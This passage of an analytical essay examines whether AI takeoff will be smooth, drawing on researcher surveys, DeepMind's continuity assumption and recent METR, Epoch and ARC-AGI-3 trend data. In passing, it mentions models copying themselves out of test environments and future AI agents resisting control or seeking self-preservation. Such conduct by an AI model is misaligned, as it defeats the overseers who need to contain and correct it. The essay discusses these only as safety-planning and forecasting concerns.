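Steinhardt turned to studying current systems in detail. He announced the research organisation Transluce on LessWrong in October 2024, and in March 2025 he introduced Docent there, a tool for analysing long transcripts of AI agents' work. This fits his view that evidence from current systems remains useful even when their trend lines are not a useful guide.

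Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to overestimate it. The MATH and MMLU benchmarks may be unusual because researchers designed both to be hard for the models of the time.

More recent evidence includes another change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several possible curves by how well each predicts data it hasn't been fitted to. It reports strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of reasoning models. A trend line fitted before those models would have been too low, but the same kind of curve-fitting later detected the change.

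Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes its writer's similar experience. In mid-January 2026 she predicted the length of the software tasks AI could complete half the time, and by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. She also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. For a while she thought it had, but when she looked more closely she found the case ambiguous.

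## Surveys that compare researchers by field

Steinhardt compared experts' and generalists' forecasts of benchmark scores, which could be checked within two years. Takeoff forecasts are much harder to check, but several surveys have recorded what different groups expect. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to directly testing the training explanation, because they asked four groups with different backgrounds the same question.

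The survey ran between November 2012 and May 2013 and covered four groups. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the second a pair of conferences in Oxford on AGI, all organised or hosted by the researchers who ran the survey. The third was a Greek association of published AI researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then gave the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

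| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The two-year answers differ in the direction that the training explanation predicts. Attendees of the philosophy conference, most of whom did no technical work, considered a very fast takeoff twice as likely as the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors did.

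But those two technical groups also gave lower answers to the 30-year question, so part of the difference may come from general doubt about superintelligence. Dividing each group's two-year median by its 30-year median roughly adjusts for this. The result is about 17% for both the philosophy and the AGI conferences, 10% for the most-cited authors and 9% for the Greek researchers. The AGI group's answer was three times that of the most-cited authors before this adjustment and 1.7 times afterwards.

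The AGI group also fits the training explanation poorly. Müller and Bostrom call this group "theoretical" when they discuss how good or bad the outcome might be, but they also write that the vast majority of its members do technical work. So the people who gave the highest probability of a fast takeoff were mostly technical. They differed from the most-cited authors in their commitment to building general AI, which probably explains why they went to an AGI conference.

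The most-cited authors may not have learned their caution from machine learning. Müller and Bostrom ranked authors by citations from all years, and the group they selected was older than the average academic. Their survey began only weeks after AlexNet's win. When asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 48% of all respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks, and the groups did not differ significantly on either.

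The samples are also small. With 29 replies, the median is the fifteenth answer, so a few people choosing 10% instead of 5% could have changed it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, and three did. They compared those three with the rest only on when human-level AI would arrive, not on takeoff.

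Conference attendance is a poor measure of training. Respondents also gave their home discipline, and there were 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers and 10 mathematicians or physicists. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous raw answers online, so anyone could sort the takeoff estimates by discipline instead, which would be a somewhat better test.

### What machine-learning authors expect

AI Impacts has surveyed many more people who publish in machine learning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 authors responded, about 15% of those contacted. The 2022 sample came from two machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added four other venues, some of which cover AI more broadly. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those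 of 2016 and 2022.

One question asked respondents how likely they thought it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Two more questions concerned the period after high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

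| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

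Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each year. In all three rounds, a majority gave the explosion argument at least about an even chance, so machine-learning researchers as a group do not dismiss the idea of an explosion. However, the word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, because someone who thought a tenfold speed-up possible but improbable might still call it broadly correct.

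The questions in the last two rows resemble Müller and Bostrom's. The machine-learning authors gave medians of 10% for two years and 50–60% for 30 years, which almost exactly match the answers from the philosophy conference. But the definitions differ. AI Impacts counted the years from a higher level of ability, so AI would need to improve less to become vastly better than humans, and this could have raised the answers. The match makes the gap between 5% and 10% in the earlier survey look less important, though it doesn't prove that philosophers and machine-learning researchers agree.

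These answers hardly moved in seven years, although the field changed a great deal. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving went from 2061 to 2047, with nearly all of that change between 2022 and 2023. Researchers evidently took new systems into account when they estimated dates. If the same results had shaped their views of takeoff, one might expect those answers to have moved too, perhaps after the scaling laws of 2020. But changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the medians, and the 41–60% answer is broad enough that views could have shifted substantially within it.

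Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about their own experience of progress. They had worked in their areas for a median of five years, and most thought progress had been faster in the second half of that time than in the first. If researchers base their expectations on this experience, many of them would expect progress to accelerate. Accelerating progress can still be continuous, but it is not what they would expect from the slowly flattening curve of a mature benchmark.

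Respondents also estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least, but they considered all five important. This is fairly close to Gleave's account of progress as tricks plus computing power. Someone who thinks progress has many causes has some reason to doubt that any one of them will produce a jump.

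AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. A survey of published authors may therefore be reaching fewer of the people who see the newest training runs.

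Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a smaller poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% considered current methods sufficient. Anyone in the first group has a reason not to extrapolate current trends all the way to AGI. The poll is weak evidence about the whole field, since the sample is small and respondents only needed to have contributed to a paper or preprint on AI.

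### Same training, different answers

Comparing people who all know machine learning also tests the explanation, because differences among them must come from something else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and divided them into academics, industry staff and AI safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

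Field asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, but he didn't ask about takeoff. The safety researchers agreed most, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), compared with 2.40 for the academics and 2.29 for the industry staff. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the other groups about technical machine-learning concepts.

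The safety sample is small, however. Every average Field reports for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field did this research, so their agreement may reflect the fellowship more than the views of safety researchers in general.

Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. He said this divide was related to Steinhardt's distinction between Engineering and Philosophy, but not the same. People who knew the safety literature were slightly less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. One central concept in that literature is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek things like self-preservation. Familiarity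 with it had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks were overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

Some written comments contradict the idea that technical training makes people trust curves. Field had given each participant one of four short readings about AI. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and added, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." Another compared the reading's reasoning to Kurzweil's use of Moore's law. Both objections resemble Yudkowsky's, but they seem to have led these respondents to be sceptical about AGI rather than to expect a sudden jump. Field published only a selection of comments, so they don't show how common the attitude is.

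For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked whether there is already a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research. Most of the company researchers thought so and expected incremental improvements to be enough. The academics more often saw large obstacles that would require new ideas.

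Nearly all of these people do research on AI, so training in the field can't easily explain the split between them. The interviewees suggested other causes. One former company researcher cited seeing first-hand how fast systems had improved and how arguments against further progress "just turned out to be false". Others said that firm believers leave universities for the companies. A professor said that academics prize scepticism, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked looking like a crackpot. People who had worked at the companies said that managers there encouraged discussion of it.

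Evidence, selection and social reward are the three rival explanations for the original split, and all three appear here within one profession. The interviews can't show how much each contributes. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They used Claude, an AI model, to sort the interviews into categories, and did not measure how closely different people would have agreed on the sorting.

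Some current researchers don't fit neatly on either side of the old debate. One interviewee, a research scientist at a leading AI company, extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming it doubles about every four months, and says that this allows you to "put it on a calendar". The scientist also believes that AI will be able to improve itself without people once it passes a threshold of ability, which includes being able to judge its own answers. The scientist calls what comes afterwards an "event horizon". This person reads curves as the training explanation describes, and follows them to the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stop working. A colleague in the same kind of job thought the whole process would be gradual.

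### Speed is not smoothness

Müller and Bostrom asked how fast AI would improve after it reached human level, and AI Impacts asked much the same question. None of these surveys quite measures whether researchers expect progress to be smooth, which is what the training explanation is about. Someone who expects capability to keep doubling every month should put the two-year probability near 100%, even though that growth involves no jump. The probability should be close to 0% for someone who expects AI to go overnight from the level of a mouse to the level of a human and then improve slowly for decades, despite the enormous discontinuity in that forecast.

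The question about the explosion argument has the same problem, since technology would speed up tenfold over five years if the pace of progress rose by only 3.9% a month. Field and colleagues asked about a continuous path, but it was the path up to automated research. A path might also be "continuous" without being "clear", because it could still be very hard to see in advance.

Wording can also change answers by more than any difference between the groups. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the next round. Even for the same milestone, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for particular years put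 it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

Random assignment lets a survey measure such effects and keeps them from creating false differences between groups that answer the same mixture of questions. It doesn't help when groups understand the same words differently. A philosopher may take "greatly surpasses" to mean godlike ability, while an engineer may think of a chess program that always wins.

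The groups also differ in age, country, employer and what they read. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, although all of them published in the same few venues. Even matching respondents perfectly on these characteristics wouldn't remove selection effects, because every survey described here sampled people who had already chosen their field. Comparing rounds of the AI Impacts series doesn't solve this either, since each round's medians come from a new sample instead of tracking the same people over time.

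### A survey that could settle it

A better study would recruit several hundred people who had just accepted places on doctoral programmes in machine learning, and similar numbers in mathematics, philosophy, economics and physics. It would survey everyone before the first term, once a year during the degree, and again a few years after it. Those who dropped out would stay in the study, since the people who leave machine learning may be the ones who never came to share its outlook.

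The survey would need separate questions about sudden jumps in progress and about its speed. One could ask how likely it is that a single step will deliver at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, within five years before or after the first AI that matches human AI researchers. The question would specify a measure of progress, such as loss, the length of tasks AI can complete, or economic output, and the measure would vary between random subgroups. A second question would ask how many months AI will take to get from human level to far beyond it. A third could ask how capable the best system will be one month before the first human-level system, which is close to what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

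The analysis would then compare how much each group's answers change. Suppose the share who expect a jump falls from 40% to 28% among machine-learning students during their training, and from 45% to 43% among philosophy students. The first drop is 12 points and the second is two, so the estimated effect of the machine-learning training is a ten-point drop. If selection explains the whole difference between the groups, they will differ at the start and the gap will stay the same. If a striking public result changes minds, expectations should shift in all the groups in the same year, though the machine-learning students may hear of it first.

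The effect of social reward is harder to separate from that of training, because students meet their colleagues and start working with graphs at the same time. The study could record what each student's supervisor and closest colleagues expect, and check whether the student's views move towards theirs. It could also ask for opinions both anonymously and in a form that colleagues would see, since a student who privately expects a jump but denies it in public has learned which views are respectable.

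Researchers should also test whether training makes people better informed or only more confident, using forecasts that can later be checked. Students could estimate how often a new benchmark record will be an improvement ten times larger than recent ones, which Erdil and Sevilla put at no more than about one in 50. If machine-learning students' estimates move towards the true rate, their training has taught them something about benchmarks. If their estimates fall well below it, the smooth curves have misled them. Questions about bridges or ships would show whether the students had come to expect smooth progress everywhere or only in AI.

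It also helps to ask people what would change their minds. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025). Students could answer similar questions, such as what they would expect of takeoff if AI did half of all AI research and the trend lines still hadn't bent. Those who had noticed the assumption behind their extrapolation should be able to say when they would give it up.

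Such a study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30% in a simple comparison. That is twelve times the number of most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. At a response rate of 10%, researchers would have to invite about 3,500 people per group, and those who chose to answer might still not be typical of their field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, though it also says that repeating questions can show how experts respond to events.

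The study would also take six or seven years, by which time AI systems may be doing much of the research the students are training for. A quicker option would be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign new students one of two histories of AI, one featuring smooth loss curves and the other AlexNet, AlphaGo and grokking, and then ask both groups about takeoff. But Field randomly assigned his four readings too, and they changed opinions only slightly, if at all. Reading a few pages about curves probably can't reproduce the effect of working with them for several years, so the training explanation could still be right even if the experiment found no effect.

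## Google DeepMind's continuity assumption and the trend lines that test it

AI companies have to plan for takeoff before anyone could finish such a study. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. Its first author is Rohin Shah, who was a doctoral student when AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019 and now heads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment. He and his 29 co-authors list five core assumptions, and the fifth is "approximate continuity".

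Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to these inputs. They make no assumption about how quickly capabilities rise from year to year. AI Impacts, by contrast, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a company got a thousand times more computing power overnight and its next model was far better, AI Impacts might record a discontinuity, while Shah and colleagues could say that the model was about as good as they would expect from its inputs.

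The assumption allows for sudden improvements, provided that they are confined to a narrow skill, don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, and are rare enough for Google DeepMind to handle at reasonable expense. Narrow gains worry the company less because a model's other abilities will probably still hold it back on real work.

Much of DeepMind's safety plan depends on the continuity assumption. If capability rises roughly in step with the inputs, the company can test its safety methods on current models, correct them as problems appear, and prepare only for the next few increases in scale. For example, it can strengthen the isolation of its test environments before models become able to copy themselves out. If AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major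 problem. They also write that protecting against completely unpredictable gains would be economically infeasible. DeepMind therefore has a practical reason to plan around continuity, regardless of how its researchers were trained.

### Fast by the calendar

Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that AI capability will jump in a short time once AI matches expert machine-learning researchers. This is consistent with their continuity assumption, which is about progress relative to inputs, including automated research.

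Suppose capability rises by one point whenever research effort doubles. If effort doubles every year, capability rises by one point a year. If AI systems then take over the research and effort doubles every month, capability rises by 12 points a year. A graph of capability against time bends sharply upwards, but a graph of capability against research effort, on a logarithmic scale, stays on the same straight line.

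To show when such a loop would speed up, they use a growth model in which AI does all the research on AI software, running on a fixed stock of computers:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is software efficiency, λ measures how much progress extra research effort produces, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ/β is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. If β is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

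The second case has a ratio of 0.83, the same value that the economist Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated from the history of computer chess. Their median estimate for other kinds of software was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, so it overestimates growth. Shah and colleagues conclude only that an accelerating loop is plausible enough to plan for, and that if one occurs, people would need AI to speed up safety research as well.

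### The evidence in the plan

Shah and colleagues first argue for continuity from how technology generally improves. When many people try to improve something, the work divides into separate problems. If overall progress is the average of 100 equal streams of work, tripling the gain from one stream raises the total gain by only 2%. If the streams depend on one another, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Hanson made a similar point in 2008 about the many small insights behind useful tools, and Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' study of historical jumps in support.

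Google DeepMind also cites a 2024 study by David Owen, which predicted combined scores on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, from the results of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. An error of 20 points could easily matter to a company trying to predict when a model will become dangerous, though it is much smaller than a leap from guessing to mastery.

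On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one increase in scale. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test that its designers had chosen because it misled language models. Both gains came with an increase in training computation of roughly ten times or more, so a smaller increase might have produced a score in between.

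They cite Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that smoother scoring removes many such jumps, but don't rely heavily on it, because they share Yudkowsky's worry about hindsight.

Google DeepMind's researchers find one argument for future jumps more persuasive than the others, which is that AI may cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. They answer that other technologies have thresholds too, yet progress in them still rarely jumps. They add that they would have to reconsider their plan anyway if a new approach replaced the current one. Their plan therefore doesn't cover the case Yudkowsky stressed in 2021, in which a powerful prototype comes from a neglected line of research.

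The Google DeepMind researchers know they are extrapolating, and they defend it. Their benchmark evidence comes from machine learning, but their first argument would make just as much sense to an economist.

### METR's time horizons

Researchers now closely follow several curves that plot capability against release dates. None of them tests DeepMind's assumption directly, because the assumption concerns inputs rather than dates, but a large jump on any of them would still need an explanation.

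The best-known trend line comes from METR, which scores tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for models from 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

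METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, a method that Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes before criticising the tasks as unrealistic. One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is 50%. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Somebody who needs 80% reliability would therefore give the same model a horizon of only 15 minutes.

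In its March 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more long tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. This is a large change of slope. METR had already suspected one in 2025, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but had only six data points.

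The newest data points are too uncertain to show whether there was also a jump. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. That is about 11 months of progress at the recent pace, or more than two years at the pace in the original paper. The interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a jump of several months' progress or an ordinary step.

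The interval is wide because METR can find a model's limit only with tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). The January set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially after METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

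Other measurements suggest that the horizon is far shorter on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart would give figures 33 times longer (about five doublings) and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, so how fast the horizon grows, as well as how long it is, may depend on the kind of work.

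OpenAI's own figures still show quick improvement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate rises from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task the agents could do at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months.

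### Epoch's combined index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability. Epoch fits one number for each model's capability and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and how steeply scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models evaluated on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare systems that were never evaluated on the same one. Shah worked with Epoch on the paper behind this method.

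Combining tests into one index smooths the result in two ways. A leap on one test barely moves the index, just as a leap in one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories barely moves the overall score. And if every model goes from failing to passing a test over a narrow range of capability, the formula gives that test a steep curve, so the index needn't jump. A simultaneous leap on most of the tests would still show up. The index is therefore a fairly good match for DeepMind's assumption, which concerns general capability, but a poor way to detect a dangerous leap in one skill.

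In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score on the index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. A year after the change, the best models were some seven points above the old trend line, or about 11 months ahead of it. The new rate has since held fairly steady. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

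There may be a small jump as well. Epoch AI compared several curves and got the best fit from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so it isn't clear from the data whether progress jumped or only sped up.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6, some readers thought it was a clearer jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the gain on the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would take it from 12 hours to 87. METR's tasks could establish only that Mythos's horizon was at least 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, disagreed that Mythos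 was a jump, pointing to a graph by Naam on which it was not far from the index's trend.

Even if AI made eight months of progress in two, as the dramatic reading holds, the model would be only six months ahead of the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds that Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation. If so, it was ahead of the trend for its date but not for its inputs, and DeepMind's assumption allows that kind of surprise.

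### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed much faster than either of these curves. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published these scores in 2026. The last column converts them to log-odds, the scale that Erdil and Sevilla used for benchmark records.

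| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The best score rose by 30 percentage points in about four months and then by 33 in under six weeks, which looks like rapid acceleration. In log-odds, it rose by about 1.1 a month in the first period and 1.0 in the second, which looks steady. Three scores are too few to choose between these readings. They also can't show a discontinuity, because a new benchmark has no earlier trend to compare them with.

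The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. Measured in log-odds, changing the harness raised the score more than all the progress since March did, though this scale exaggerates differences close to 100%.

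This result is the hardest one here to reconcile with DeepMind's assumption. Shah and colleagues had warned that scaling studies usually keep the surrounding software fixed, and that better software might produce larger jumps. They were especially worried that outsiders could find such an improvement and apply it to a model already on sale, giving many users abilities that nobody had tested. Astra's gain needed no new training run, but it was on one benchmark and the features took research effort to develop, so it doesn't clearly contradict the assumption.

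### Two years of progress in one

The strongest evidence so far of a feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on the company's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

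This too is a change of slope, but outsiders could hardly have seen it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger TheZvi observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training computation faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching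 up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

Testing DeepMind's assumption would require plotting these gains against all the inputs. Anthropic's progress apparently curves upwards when plotted against training computation alone. Including the research done by AI might straighten the line, but nobody knows how much research AI does. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had made each researcher more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

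Because these estimates are so far apart, a defender of continuity could explain almost any acceleration by assuming enough AI labour. Shah and colleagues say that a drastic acceleration relative to inputs would count as a jump, but applying that rule requires measuring AI labour separately from its results.

Outsiders can't do this with the published report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who helped fit the 2020 scaling laws, defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a road map for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

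### Three readings of the same curves

Nathan Lambert, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning and now trains language models, expects much less from the feedback loop. He wrote Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in reply to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up twofold and eventually a hundredfold or more. He argued that in the areas benchmarks measure, AI capabilities "aren't accelerating, they're continuing".

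Lambert doesn't take a steep benchmark curve as a sign of rapidly growing intelligence, because companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They can't train on the test questions, but they can pay thousands or millions of dollars for new data that look practically identical. A score that goes from near zero to near perfect in a year may mainly show that researchers decided the test was within reach. He wrote this before ARC-AGI-3 existed, but that benchmark's curve has the shape he described.

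He also uses his own research to explain why automation won't speed everything up. While training a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that an AI optimising a narrow score would be unlikely to make. If METR's result at Anthropic holds up, it counts against his forecast of no obvious acceleration. But the result concerns well-specified tasks, and he had allowed that very good coding systems might bring a few more years of rapid progress.

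Shah expects an intelligence explosion eventually, but a gradual one. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he called an unexpected leap in capability pretty unlikely, because "we've just seen enough examples of AI development now" to know that it goes fairly smoothly. In 2019 he said little about why takeoff should be gradual. His 2025 answer is close to what the training explanation predicts, but someone convinced by the evidence alone would say the same.

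Shah expects the explosion to take years, for reasons that have little to do with trend curves. He distinguishes AI as a tool, which makes researchers more productive, from AI as a population of new researchers that people can copy freely. Only the second could change how growth works. Chip designers, for example, went from drawing circuits by hand to using design software without setting off explosive growth. A superhuman programmer would still be a tool, because it produces ideas for only one part of AI research. Shah also expects the first fully automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so costs would have to fall before the loop could run at full speed.

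Ryan Greenblatt expects a faster loop, in which automated research compresses several years of AI progress into one. He also warned that benchmarks look smooth partly because of researchers' incentives. Yet TheZvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic, which suggests he underestimated how soon the loop would start to matter.

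All three men have first-hand knowledge of machine learning, which could explain why none of them bases his forecast on a single insight that suddenly produces superhuman AI. Their training can't explain why they disagree about the loop, which depends on how much of research AI can take over, what the first automated researchers will cost and how far data and experiments will hold them back. Past curves contain little information about any of these. Three people are also too few to show how common each view is among researchers, and these three are of interest partly because their views differ.

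People from other backgrounds disagree about the same graphs. Marcus, who trained in cognitive science, saw Mythos as close to the trend. Naam, one of the software veterans who expected a gradual takeoff in 2014, still doubts that the steepest charts describe real work. Doctoral students are also no longer the main audience for these curves. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart as obsessively as AI researchers do. If looking at smooth curves is enough to make people expect smooth progress, investors should be starting to expect it too. Surveys that compare machine-learning researchers with everyone else should then find a smaller difference than they would have in 2015.
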